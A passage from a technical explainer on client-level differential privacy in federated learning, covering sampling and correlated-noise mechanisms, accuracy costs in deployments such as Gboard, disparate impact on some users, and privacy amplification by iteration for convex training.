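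A developer can't assume that every formula for independent sampling still applies. Che and Xu's theorem covers only the comparison from a dataset with the participant to one without, so the other direction needs a separate check. Accountants that track the full privacy loss distribution can't use the independent-sampling distribution, because it understates the loss in parts of the range. For one participation in 256 rounds, with z = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Rényi calculation gives an ε of 0.93, while a direct calculation of the correct distribution gives 0.33. The theorem also doesn't cover fixed batch sizes, and Che and Xu leave open what happens when a server turns away surplus participants.

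A fixed count may be the best choice. In *Less Random, More Private*, Dong and Özgür (2026) compare all schemes in which each example draws its schedule independently and joins k rounds on average. They show that choosing exactly k rounds uniformly at random is optimal when the noise is very small or very large. With little noise, a participant's privacy loss is roughly the number of rounds it joined divided by 2z², so participants who happen to join many rounds determine the guarantee. In more than 60 realistic settings, a fixed count reduced the required noise by up to 9.6%.

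On phones, the main obstacle is that a client has to be online in the rounds it picked. A client can skip a round it misses without harming privacy, because it then contributes less. But making up for the missed round in the next convenient one weakens privacy, because the client's schedule then depends on when the phone is usually free.

### Noise that cancels across rounds

Another approach correlates the noise across rounds and does not rely on keeping participation secret. The model after t rounds is the starting model plus the sum of all the updates so far, so its accuracy depends on the noise in that sum. Independent noise accumulates over the rounds. If the noise is instead correlated so that it partly cancels, the sums can be more accurate for the same privacy guarantee.

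DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) uses this idea. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) introduced it for data that arrive in any order. At each step, the algorithm picks the model w that minimises ⟨s, w⟩ + (c/2)‖w‖², where s is the noisy sum of all gradients so far and c is a constant. If w is unconstrained, the minimiser is w = −s/c. Gradient descent starting from zero with step size 1/c would reach the same point.

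The noisy sums come from a binary tree. For four rounds with updates x₁ to x₄, the tree contains seven sums:

- the four single updates
- the two pairs, x₁ + x₂ and x₃ + x₄
- the total, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄

The server adds noise once to each of the seven values, then builds every running sum from as few of these noisy values as possible. For example, it estimates the sum of the first three updates by adding the noisy x₃ to the noisy sum of the first pair.

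Let S = 1, and suppose each client joins one round, and everyone may know which. With independent noise, each round's update gets noise of variance z², so the noise in the four running sums has variance z², 2z², 3z² and 4z². In the tree, a client affects three sums (its round's update, a pair and the total), each by at most 1, so the sensitivity is √3 and each sum needs noise of variance 3z² for the same ε. The third running sum adds two of these noisy sums, so its noise has variance 6z². The other running sums use one each, so their noise has variance 3z².

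The tree is thus worse over four rounds, with a combined variance of 15z² instead of 10z². When the number of rounds is a power of two, the tree has lower variance from 32 rounds onward. For 1,024 rounds, a client affects 11 of the tree's sums, and a running sum uses about five of the tree's sums on average. The average variance is then about 55z², compared with about 512z² for independent noise.

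Matrix-factorisation mechanisms are designed to improve on the tree's noise pattern. The running sums are Ax, where x lists the updates and A is the matrix with ones on and below the diagonal. The mechanism factors A into a product BC, adds independent noise Z to Cx, and multiplies the result by B. When C is invertible, this is equivalent to adding the correlated noise C⁻¹Z to the updates, as *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) describes. For a client that joins once, the sensitivity is the length of the longest column of C. The noise added to the updates is independent when C is the identity matrix, and the tree is another special case.

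A good choice for four rounds is B = C = √A, the matrix square root. Its first column is (1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16), with a squared length of 1.49. In each round, the server then adds fresh noise of variance 1.49z², minus half of the fresh noise from the previous round, an eighth of that from two rounds back and a sixteenth of that from three rounds back. The table shows the variance of each running sum in units of z²:

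| Running sum after | Independent noise | Tree | Matrix square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.49 |
| Round 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.86 |
| Round 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.07 |
| Round 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.21 |
| All four combined | 10 | 15 | 7.63 |

None of this requires random participation or secrecy, but a client must not join too often. If a client may join two rounds, its effects add up, and the squared sensitivity depends on how far apart the rounds are. With the matrix square root, it is 4.49 for rounds 1 and 2 but 3.11 for rounds 1 and 4. Systems that use correlated noise therefore benefit from limiting the number of times each client joins and requiring a minimum gap between those rounds. A phone can enforce both itself by recording when it last took part. The guarantees for Google's keyboard models come from methods of this kind.

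According to *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025), correlated noise can do much better than independent noise when sampling is not available, as in much of federated learning. When secret sampling is possible and the noise has to be large, sampling with independent noise can do better than correlated noise.

### Combining correlated noise with sampling

Ideally, a system would use both, but the analysis is difficult. The moments accountant adds up the privacy losses of separate rounds, which requires fresh noise in each round. If the noise is correlated across rounds, later rounds reveal something about the noise in earlier ones, so we can't simply add the losses.

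One way around this is to use a banded matrix C, in which each update affects only b consecutive entries of Cx. If a client's participations are at least b rounds apart, their effects don't overlap, and the analysis can treat them separately. Dong and Ganesh (2026), in *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling*, build this separation into the sampling scheme. Their scheme gives the same privacy as cyclic Poisson sampling, an earlier scheme for banded matrices, when the noise is large, and strictly better privacy when it is moderate or small. It also extends to user-level privacy when one example belongs to several users. Their accountant estimates the privacy loss from many random runs of a Monte Carlo simulation.

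*Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* gives two procedures for computing bounds without the simulation when each example appears in one random batch per pass. *Optimization Risk Bounds for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Trained by DP-SGD with Correlated Noise* (2026) adds a formula for one correlated-noise method with fixed-size batches drawn without replacement.

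Che and Xu extend their comparison to correlated noise when the signs in the matrix CᵀC meet a condition that a computer can check quickly. Their proof covers updates fixed in advance. It is still an open question whether the comparison holds when updates depend on earlier models, as they do in real training.

All these combinations again require secret, random participation. They suit a hospital consortium or a data centre with a trustworthy server better than a network of phones, where a limit on participation is much easier to enforce than a random schedule.

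## What client-level privacy costs in accuracy and computation

Clipping and noise both slow training down, and the privacy budget limits how many rounds a developer can run to make up for it. The model is therefore less accurate when there are few clients. With enough clients, the server can average so many updates per round that the noise hardly matters, and the main drawback is extra computation.

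### Handwritten digits with 100 to 10,000 clients

In 2017, Geyer and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, to measure the effect of the number of clients. They sorted the images by digit and gave each client 600, so most clients had only two of the ten digits. Training stopped when δ, calculated for ε = 8, reached a preset limit.

| Clients | Limit on δ | Average clients per round | Rounds | Accuracy |
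|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, without privacy | none | 100 | 380 | 97% |
| 100 | 10⁻³ | 50 | 11 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 220 | 54 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 508 | 412 | 96% |

With 100 clients, half joined each round and the privacy budget ran out after 11 rounds. MNIST has only enough images for 100 clients, so the runs with more clients used each image about 10 or 100 times. The rise in accuracy from 78% to 96% therefore came from having more clients rather than more varied data. The larger runs also had to meet a stricter δ, so the gap would be wider at equal δ.

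The stated ε of 8 is too low. It includes the privacy loss of only a single run, but Geyer and colleagues chose the noise, the number of clients per round and two other settings by a grid search on the private data. It also omits the privacy loss from the unprotected median and the fixed number of clients per round.

They suggested that several hundred hospitals could train this way, because even 78% accuracy is far higher than any client could reach alone. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, since a client that has seen only two digits can't recognise the other eight. A real hospital usually sees most of the relevant conditions, so its own model would be a stronger baseline.

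### Next-word prediction for 763,430 Reddit users

McMahan and colleagues reported a much smaller loss of accuracy for their Reddit model. It predicted the next word correctly 17.49% of the time with privacy (ε = 4.6, δ = 10⁻⁹) and 17.62% without. The test set had 75,122 tokens, so each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 0.14 percentage points, roughly the size of the difference between them.

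Private training needs about 60 times as many local training sessions. Without privacy, training reached 17.5% accuracy in 4,120 rounds of 100 users, or 412,000 sessions. The private version needs 4,980 rounds with an average of 5,000 users, or 24.9 million sessions. The average user would train 33 times per run, compared with about 0.5 times without privacy.

McMahan and colleagues trained with 100 users per round instead of running those 24.9 million sessions. They used the noise that a run with 5,000 users per round would have in its average (σ = 0.003, with S = 15) and measured the resulting model's accuracy. The noise multiplier is z = σ · (users per round)/S, so with 100 users it is only 0.02, which gives no meaningful privacy. With 5,000 users it is 1, and the accountant can calculate ε for that case without any training.

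The shortcut depends on the assumption that, at the same σ, averaging over more users doesn't lower accuracy. A test compared a model trained with 100 users per round to one trained with 1,250, both with σ = 0.012 and S = 15, and their accuracy curves were almost identical. This doesn't directly confirm the result for 5,000 users, but a larger sample should make the average update more accurate.

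Google later repeated the test on real phones in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. Runs with 500 phones per round and z = 0.54 ended with accuracy about equal to or slightly below that of runs with 6,500 phones per round and z = 7. The comparison covered more than three language tasks.

The same shortcut gives the accuracy for other noise levels. All ε values in this table are for δ = 10⁻⁹ and about 5,000 rounds:

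| σ | Users per round | Accuracy | ε with 763,430 users | ε with 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 5,000 | 17.49% | 4.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.006 | 1,667 | 17.04% | 2.31 | 0.99 |
| 0.012 | 1,250 | 16.33% | 2.04 | 0.99 |

With 763,430 users, lowering ε from 4.63 to 2.04 reduces accuracy by more than a percentage point. With 100 million users, even the most accurate private model has an ε of 1.15. For comparison, McMahan and colleagues found that training a keyboard model on public social media posts instead of more representative text lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

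### Why more clients help

The noise in the average update has standard deviation zS/C, where C is the expected number of clients per round, so a larger C means less noise for the same z. The sampling rate is q = C/K for a population of K clients, so a larger population allows a large C with a small q. If C and K both grow tenfold and z is unchanged, the noise in the average falls by a factor of ten, while q stays the same and so does ε for a fixed δ.

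A small consortium has neither advantage. Suppose ten hospitals all take part in 100 rounds and want ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻³, which is a weak guarantee. The exact formula for Gaussian noise requires z ≈ 4.8, so every parameter of the average gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.48S. In a model with a million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 480S, while the average update has a length of at most S. By comparison, the noise in the Reddit model with 5,000 users per round has a length of about 3.5, and S is 15. The hospitals would have to train a far smaller model, run far fewer rounds or protect only individual records.

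Population size also matters for DP-FTRL because it limits how many rounds can pass before a client participates again. At 6,500 phones per round, training must start reusing phones after about 128 rounds if the population is 830,000, or about 2,550 rounds if it is 16.6 million.

Sampling more phones per round can improve privacy even though it shortens the gap between a phone's participations. In *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) raised the number of phones per round from 6,500 to 12,000 for a Brazilian Portuguese model and increased the noise multiplier in proportion. The minimum gap fell from 2,001 rounds to 1,181, so a phone could join twice instead of once. ε still fell from 1.25 to 0.98 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and accuracy stayed about the same.

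The benefit changes in steps because the required noise jumps whenever the schedule forces a phone to participate one more time. With 10 million phones and 6,500 per round, this first happens after about 1,540 rounds. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises choosing the number of rounds and clients so that training ends just before a jump.

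### Google's keyboard models

Gboard is the best-documented deployment. Federated learning for Gboard began as a proof of concept in 2017, and formal privacy guarantees followed in 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). By May 2025, Google had replaced all of Gboard's federated language models with differentially private ones.

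In live tests for five European languages, the first large group of private models, from 2023, clearly beat the older models, which predicted words from counts of short word sequences. In German, for example, the accuracy of next-word suggestions rose by 12.5%. The private models were also compared with a stronger baseline, neural networks trained without privacy. For American English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, accuracy was 0.1–0.4% higher with privacy, although American users picked suggestions 0.4% less often. These small differences don't mean that privacy improves accuracy, since the private models also benefited from pretraining on public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds of training in one test.

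McMahan, Xu and Zhang list the guarantees of newer models. Each guarantee protects one device, uses zero-out adjacency and has δ = 10⁻¹⁰, so the ε values are directly comparable. The population estimate for Mexico comes from the 2023 study.

| Language model | Estimated devices | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 1.23 |
| Indonesian | 8.9 million | 2.74 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.2 million | 4.00 |
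| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 million | 8.19 |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 10 million | 11.58 |

In the first four rows, the guarantee is weaker where the population is smaller, so speakers in Portugal get much less formal protection than those in Brazil. Mexico doesn't fit this pattern. One likely reason is that phones there returned to training too soon. In an earlier Mexican model, the minimum gap between a phone's participations was only 343 rounds, although the population would have allowed about 1,530.

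Comparing these values directly with the ε of 8 from the MNIST experiment would be misleading, because δ is so different. At the δ of 10⁻³ that Geyer and colleagues used for 100 clients, the Spanish model's ε would be about 1.8 instead of 4.

Google's guarantees cover a single training run. They don't include the privacy loss from tuning settings or from choosing the final model through live tests, and they don't protect the public text used for pretraining. They hold only if Google adds the noise correctly.

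Daly and colleagues built a system that increases the spacing between each phone's participations. Phones upload encrypted training data in advance, and protected hardware on the server does the training, so training no longer has to wait for particular phones to be available. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the minimum gap rose from 561 rounds to 1,822, and the maximum number of participations fell from eight to three. The noise multiplier needed for the same privacy guarantee fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

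Zero-concentrated differential privacy has a parameter ρ, which caps the Rényi divergence of every order a above 1 at ρa. In a live test with 3.5 million devices per group, a new English model had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these values correspond to ε of about 4.1 and 7.5. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected did not change meaningfully, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

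### Larger language models

Gboard's models are small by current standards. The newer ones in the table have about 6.4 million parameters because they have to run quickly on a phone, and Daly and colleagues had trained models of at most 10 million parameters on the new system. It is much less clear how much client-level privacy reduces accuracy and increases computation for models with billions of parameters.

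Ganesh and Charles (2025) point out in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that most work on private training still protects single examples. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) evaluates user-level privacy for text generation.

Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, compared two ways of getting a user-level guarantee when one organisation holds all the data:

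- In example-level sampling, the trainer draws individual examples. The accountant then has to allow for several examples from the same user in one batch.
- In user-level sampling, the trainer draws users and limits each user's combined contribution, much as DP-FedAvg does.

A new accountant gave tight guarantees for example-level sampling, which made its comparison with user-level sampling fair. Charles and colleagues found that example-level sampling did better in some settings, but user-level sampling was significantly better for strong privacy or a large computing budget, and was also better when each user's examples were diverse. This agrees with the Reddit results, where more computation provided most of the privacy. Having too few users can still be an obstacle, and *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* notes a major drop in performance when a fine-tuning dataset has few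 users.

Federated fine-tuning of large models usually relies on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each large weight matrix and trains a small correction to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a correction of rank 8, this cuts the number of trained values from 16.8 million to 65,536. At equal σ, the noise vector is then 16 times shorter. However, if B gets noise E and A gets noise F, the correction becomes

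(B + E)(A + F) = BA + BF + EA + EF,

and the last term grows with the square of the noise level.

*Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) reports that private federated LoRA methods still lose a noticeable amount of accuracy, even though its own goal is only to protect single examples. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) also protects single examples, but has clients share their models' responses to public prompts instead of parameters. The ε values for example-level methods can't be compared with Gboard's, which cover everything on a device. In *DP-FedLoRA* (2025), each client clips its LoRA matrices and adds noise before uploading them, which usually reduces accuracy much more than adding noise to the sum of the clients' updates.

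### Which clients lose more accuracy

A small average loss can hide a larger one for some clients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained next-word models on 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 per round. Two models trained with clipping and noise reached just over 18% accuracy, and one trained without them reached 18.3%. They then compared users by the size of their vocabulary:

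- Users with 500 to 1,000 different words got worse predictions from the private model.
- Users with large vocabularies got about equally good predictions from both.
- Users with extremely small vocabularies got much better predictions from the private model. They wrote mostly in emojis and special symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder that was trivial to predict.

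Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that users with bigger vocabularies lose more accuracy, but their measurements support this only up to the middle of the range of vocabulary sizes.

Their explanation is that, early in training, the model predicts only the most popular words. Users who write simple texts send short updates that are not clipped and point in similar directions, so their sum stands out from the noise. Unusual texts produce longer updates, which clipping shortens and noise more easily obscures. The private models also predicted a narrower range of words.

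The noise multiplier (z) in this experiment was only about 0.01, so the models had no meaningful privacy guarantee. Under McMahan and colleagues' shortcut, the results estimate what would happen with 10,000 users per round and z = 1, which would need a population far larger than 80,000.

McMahan and colleagues looked for a similar bias by counting how many of each model's top ten predictions were among the 10, 50 or 100 most common words. Noise barely changed these counts until it was strong enough to reduce overall accuracy. The check pooled all users' text, so it could have missed a loss of accuracy in one group.

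The evidence from example-level training is clearer but also mixed. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of eights in MNIST to 500 and trained a model with an ε of 6.23. Its accuracy on eights was 77%, compared with 97% without privacy, while accuracy on twos fell only from 99% to 98%. Clipping without noise gave 93% on eights, so most of the loss came from combining clipping with noise.

In a similar experiment, *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that accuracy dropped by 68 percentage points for the rare digit and 7 for the others. On two census datasets, though, the minority group didn't always lose more accuracy, so rarity alone doesn't predict a large loss. How much a group's data differ from everyone else's and how hard they are to learn probably matter too.

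Some clients lose out because they never take part. In Google's older system, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices contributed to a Japanese model over 38 days. The server was more likely to use phones that were available often or at unpopular times. The new system used data from 17.8 million devices, all equally often, after collecting it for about six days.

A client can also adapt the finished model to its own data. *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (2020) found that many participants had no reason to join federated training, because a model trained only on their own data worked better for them. On Reddit text, this was true of most participants when the server combined updates using a median designed to resist manipulation. After local adaptation, the federated model worked better for them than their own models did. If the adapted model stays on the phone,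 it reveals nothing more about the client to others.

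## How hiding intermediate models lowers the bound in convex training

The ε values for the Reddit and Gboard models are composition bounds, so they hold even against someone who sees every intermediate model. Under late release, also called the hidden-state or last-iterate setting, the server keeps the intermediate models secret and publishes only the final one. Later rounds then add noise on top of a client's contribution before an observer sees it. The proved reduction in privacy loss is called amplification by iteration. The proofs in this section cover convex training, which includes linear and logistic regression but not neural networks.

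### A model with one parameter

Suppose the model is a single number, and each round adds noise with standard deviation s to it. One client takes part once and shifts the model by g. If the server publishes the model right after that round, an observer has to detect a shift of g in noise of size s, so the signal-to-noise ratio is g/s.

Now suppose the server releases the model only after k noisy rounds, including the client's own. The final model still contains the shift g, but also k independent noise terms with a combined standard deviation of s√k. The ratio falls to g/(s√k), which is a tenfold drop for k = 100.

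This ratio is the μ of Gaussian differential privacy, so the exact formula for Gaussian noise converts it to ε. The table uses g = s (a noise multiplier of 1) and δ = 10⁻⁵, and assumes the observer knows which round the client joined.

| Noisy rounds before release, k | Signal-to-noise ratio | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.38 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Noise added before the client's round would also help in this example, but the count excludes it because, in real training, the client's own round can erase its effect.

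By contrast, if a client shifts the model by g in each of T rounds, the shifts add up to Tg and the noise to s√T. The final ratio of shift to noise is √T · g/s, the same as under composition. Releasing only the final model therefore does not improve the privacy bound here for a hospital that joins every round.

Most phones are somewhere in between. For example, a client might join 10 of 1,000 rounds, at rounds 1, 101, 201 and so on up to 901. Composition gives a ratio of √10 · g/s, or about 3.2 g/s, while late release gives 10g/(s√1,000), or about 0.32 g/s. Secret random sampling with q = 0.01 also gives about 0.32 g/s when the noise is large, even if the server publishes every model. Late release gives about the same saving here without needing participation to be random or secret.

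### Convex, smooth and contractive

In real training, each update depends on the current model, so later rounds can magnify or shrink a client's shift. Three definitions describe when they can't magnify it:

- A loss function f is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph.
- It is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved: ‖∇f(w) − ∇f(w′)‖ ≤ β‖w − w′‖.
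- A map ψ is contractive if it never moves two points further apart: ‖ψ(w) − ψ(w′)‖ ≤ ‖w − w′‖.

A gradient step w − η∇f(w) on a convex, β-smooth loss is contractive if η is at most 2/β. With one parameter, a step multiplies the gap between two nearby models by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature of the loss. The curvature of a convex, β-smooth loss lies between 0 and β, so the factor lies between −1 and 1 and the gap doesn't grow. A loss that isn't convex has negative curvature somewhere, and there the factor exceeds 1.

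Suppose every round after the client's multiplies all distances by a factor c before adding its noise. This affects both the client's shift and the noise already in the model, so the ratio at release is

(g/s) · c^(k−1) / √(1 + c² + c⁴ + … + c^(2(k−1))).

For k = 10, the ratio is 0.32 g/s with c = 1 and only 0.0017 g/s with c = 1/2. With c = 2 it is 0.87 g/s, so waiting barely lowers it, because the new noise is too small compared with the magnified shift.

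### The theorem and its proof

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, proved that the one-parameter calculation carries over to any sequence of contractive steps in any number of dimensions. They compare two runs that start from different models, w₀ and w₀′. Both go through the same T contractive maps, and each map is followed by fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate:

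wₜ₊₁ = ψₜ₊₁(wₜ) + Zₜ₊₁.

The Rényi divergence of order a between the two final models is then at most

a · ‖w₀ − w₀′‖² / (2Tσ²).

For T = 1, this bound is the usual formula for one release with Gaussian noise. Keeping the intermediate models secret divides that formula by T, just as the squared signal-to-noise ratio fell by a factor of k above. The bound is exact when the maps leave the model unchanged, so the one-parameter example is the worst case.

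The difficulty in the proof is that after a few nonlinear steps, nobody can write down the distribution of the model. Feldman and colleagues avoid this by using a mixture of distance and divergence. The z-shifted divergence between distributions P and Q is the smallest divergence from Q that one can reach by first moving every outcome of P by at most z. The number z acts as an allowance for a difference that the noise has not hidden yet. Two rules describe how it changes:

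- Training steps: if both runs apply the same contractive map, the shifted divergence doesn't rise. If their maps differ by at most g, it still doesn't rise, provided that the allowance grows by g.
- Noise: when both runs add Gaussian noise, the allowance can shrink by any amount b, at a cost of ab²/(2σ²) in divergence. This cost is the divergence between the noise and the same noise shifted by b.

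Take a client that joins one round, with k noisy rounds before release. The proof compares training with and without that client:

1. Before the client's round, the two runs have the same distribution, so the divergence and the allowance are both zero.
2. In the client's round, the two maps differ by at most g. The allowance rises to g and the divergence stays at zero.
3. The noise of that round reduces the allowance by g/k, at a cost of a(g/k)²/(2σ²).
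4. Every later round applies the same contractive map to both runs, which costs nothing. Its noise then reduces the allowance by another g/k at the same cost.
5. After k rounds the allowance is zero, so the shifted divergence is now the ordinary one. The total cost is k · a(g/k)²/(2σ²) = ag²/(2kσ²).

The bound is lower because it grows with the square of the shift being hidden. Hiding a shift of g in four pieces of g/4 gives a bound 4 · (1/4)² = 1/4 as large as hiding it all at once.

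The allowance rises in every round the client joins. The noise can reduce it at any pace, but not below zero, because noise can't mask a contribution the client hasn't made yet.

### Early and late contributors

Feldman and colleagues apply the theorem to training that uses each of n examples once, in a fixed order. If no gradient is longer than L, replacing an example moves the model by at most 2ηL, and each step adds noise of size ησ. The divergence for the example in position t is then at most

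2aL² / (σ²(n + 1 − t)).

Hiding the intermediate models doesn't lower the bound for the last example, but it makes the bound for the first n times smaller. The first example's ε shrinks by a factor of about √n, so with 10,000 examples it is about a hundred times smaller than the last example's.

The proof works for any fixed order, so the order can be public and need not be random. Late release also helps when the noise is weak, where sampling helps less. Sampling with q = 0.001 reduces an ε of 10 only to 3.1, whereas k hidden rounds divide the signal-to-noise ratio by √k however weak the noise is.

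A guarantee that covers everyone can be no stronger than the last contributor's. One remedy is to finish training on data that need no protection, such as data from a product's developers or early testers who opted in. If the last m steps use only such data, at least m noisy steps follow every private example, and the noise can be about √m times smaller for the same guarantee. A federated system could do the same by reserving its last rounds for volunteers. Empty rounds that add only noise would hide the earlier clients equally well, but they would make the model less accurate.

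Another remedy is to stop after a random number of steps, so that no person's example is certain to be used last. The divergence for every example is then at most 4aL² ln(n)/(nσ²). However, the proof requires σ to be at least L√(2a(a − 1)), and with that much noise the final ε for a single model is no better than without amplification. The method helps when the same people's data train many models. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about n models then have the same privacy guarantee as one.

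The analysis also allows several passes over the data. For n passes over n examples in the same fixed order, composition gives a divergence of 2naL²/σ², whereas releasing only the final model gives less than 4aL²/σ². This second bound is at most twice the last example's privacy loss in a single pass.

### Why the bound can stop growing

Even under late release, the bounds above keep growing as training continues. In the one-parameter example, a client that pushes the model to the right in every round can move it arbitrarily far. But if the server keeps the model inside an interval of length D, by moving it back to the nearest end whenever it leaves, the models trained with and without the client can never differ by more than D.

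Look at the last R rounds. At their start, the runs differ by at most D, whatever happened before. During these rounds the client adds at most Rg, and the noise adds up to s√R. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore at most

(D + Rg)/(s√R).

The bound is smallest at R = D/g, where it equals 2√(Dg)/s. This doesn't depend on the number of rounds, T. Composition gives √T · g/s, which is larger once T exceeds 4D/g, or 4,000 rounds when D = 1 and g = 0.001.

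Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved such a result for training on random batches. They assume convex, smooth losses with gradients no longer than L, a learning rate small enough for contraction, and a convex set of allowed models with diameter D. After each step, the trainer moves the model to the nearest point of that set, which is itself a contractive map. For n examples, the Rényi divergence of order a is at most a constant times

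(aL²/(n²σ²)) · min(T, Dn/(Lη)).

The first term in the minimum is the usual composition bound with sampling, and the second gives the plateau. A batch of b examples includes the example that differs between the two datasets with probability b/n, and that example then moves the model by about ηL/b. The batch size cancels, so the two runs drift apart by about ηL/n per step on average and need about Dn/(Lη) steps to reach opposite ends of the allowed set.

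Their argument reduces the comparison of two full training runs to a simpler problem in three steps:

1. Differential privacy asks for a comparison of two runs that start from the same model and use different data for all T steps.
2. All but the last R steps can be ignored, because both models are in the allowed set when those R steps begin. It is enough to compare runs of R steps on different data, from starting points at most D apart.
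3. Half of the noise variance in these R steps hides the differing example, using amplification by sampling. This leaves two runs on the same data from different starting points, and the other half of the noise hides the distance between them.

Up to a constant, the total cost is

(aL²/σ²) · (R/n² + D²/(η²L²R)).

A larger R exposes the differing example more often but also adds more noise to hide the initial distance. The two terms are equal at R = Dn/(ηL), which produces the plateau.

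A matching lower bound shows that no proof could improve the upper bound by more than a constant factor. Altschuler and Talwar compare two datasets. On the first, every gradient is zero, so the model takes a random walk in an interval of length D. On the second, one example pushes the model to the right whenever it is in the batch. An attacker can check whether the final model lies in the right half, which has probability 1/2 without the pushes. With the pushes, even a walk that was at the far left 0.75 · Dn/(Lη) steps before the end will very probably finish in the right half, because they move it by about 3D/4. The lower bound requires D to be large compared with a single step and with the accumulated noise. Its constant is only 10⁻⁷, so it establishes how the privacy loss scales but gives little information about its actual size.

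Training often ends long before the bound reaches its plateau. With D = L = 1, η = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the plateau starts near 100,000 rounds, up to a constant. Training on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, so the minimum is still T and the bound is no better than composition with sampling.

For client-level privacy with K equally weighted clients, the average shift per round is S/K, so the plateau would start near DK/S rounds. Even if the allowed set were no wider than one clipped update (D = S), the plateau would start near K rounds, which for the Reddit model is about 150 times as many as private training needed. With ten hospitals and D = 20S, it would start near 200 rounds, which a real training run could easily exceed.

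Some common training choices also weaken the result. If the learning rate decays in proportion to t^(−c), the bound rises slowly, in proportion to T^c, instead of levelling off. If batches follow a fixed order, the bound has an extra term for the last exposure, of order aL²/(b²σ²). The result covers only the last model, and publishing the average of all the models is provably less private in fixed-order training.

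### Strongly convex losses

A loss is m-strongly convex if subtracting (m/2)‖w‖² leaves it convex, which means its curvature is at least m everywhere. Adding the common regularisation penalty (m/2)‖w‖² to a convex loss makes it m-strongly convex. A gradient step with a small learning rate η then multiplies the distance between two models by at most c = 1 − ηm. With ηm = 0.01, the shift a client causes in the model shrinks to at most 37% of its original size after 100 steps and 0.7% after 500. The effect of old contributions therefore fades even if nothing limits how far the model can move.

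Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, used this to derive a bound for many passes over the data. Suppose each pass consists of B batches in a fixed order. Let g be the shift from replacing one example and s the noise per step. If j noisy steps remain, counting the one that uses the example, the divergence from that one use is at most

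ρⱼ = (ag²/(2s²)) · c^(2(j−1)) / (1 + c² + … + c^(2(j−1))).

This is the same expression as in the one-parameter example, squared and multiplied by a/2. For an example that has j noisy steps left in the last pass, the total over K passes is at most

ρ_h · (1 − r^(K−1))/(1 − r) + ρⱼ,

where h is B/2 rounded down and r = c^(2(B−h)). The first term covers all the earlier passes. It is a geometric series, because each further pass reduces the loss from the passes before it by the factor r, so it never exceeds ρ_h/(1 − r).

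In one example, there are 50 records in batches of 2, and c is 0.98. For a record in the last batch of each pass, the earlier passes, however many there are, together add at most 16% to the privacy loss from the record's final use. Shuffling the records into batches at the start of training improves the bound further, because a record is then unlikely to be in the last batch.

Ye and Shokri show that after 1/(ηm) + n/b passes, or 75 in the same example, the shuffled bound is smaller than the composition bound with sampling. Composition may therefore be good enough for a model that trains quickly, as the paper's title suggests.

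For strongly convex losses, Altschuler and Talwar independently found that the privacy bound plateaus after roughly 1/(ηm) steps, up to logarithmic factors. This number of steps hardly depends on the number of examples, unlike for merely convex losses, so the plateau is much easier to reach with a large dataset.

### Shifted interpolation

All these proofs use Rényi divergences, and converting them to ε and δ loses some precision. Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024) avoid this loss in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* by working directly with the trade-off between an attacker's false alarms and misses.

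Let w be the run with the client and w′ the run without, with round maps φ and φ′. Bok and colleagues construct a third, imaginary run w̃ that starts out identical to w′ at some chosen round τ and ends up identical to w:

w̃ₜ₊₁ = pₜ₊₁ φ(wₜ) + (1 − pₜ₊₁) φ′(w̃ₜ) + Zₜ₊₁.

The weight p reaches 1 in the final round, so w̃ and w then coincide. The imaginary run uses the same noise as w, which makes it possible to bound the distance between the two in every round. Compared with w′, it receives a small extra push bₜ in each round, and that round's noise hides the push with a signal-to-noise ratio of bₜ/s. The squares of these ratios add up, so the final model is μ-Gaussian differentially private with

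μ = √(Σₜ bₜ²)/s.

The pushes play the same role as the reductions of the allowance in the earlier proof. Choosing a later starting round τ leaves fewer rounds that count toward the privacy bound but requires larger pushes, so the choice of τ is a compromise.

For strongly convex losses and steps that use all the data, this gives

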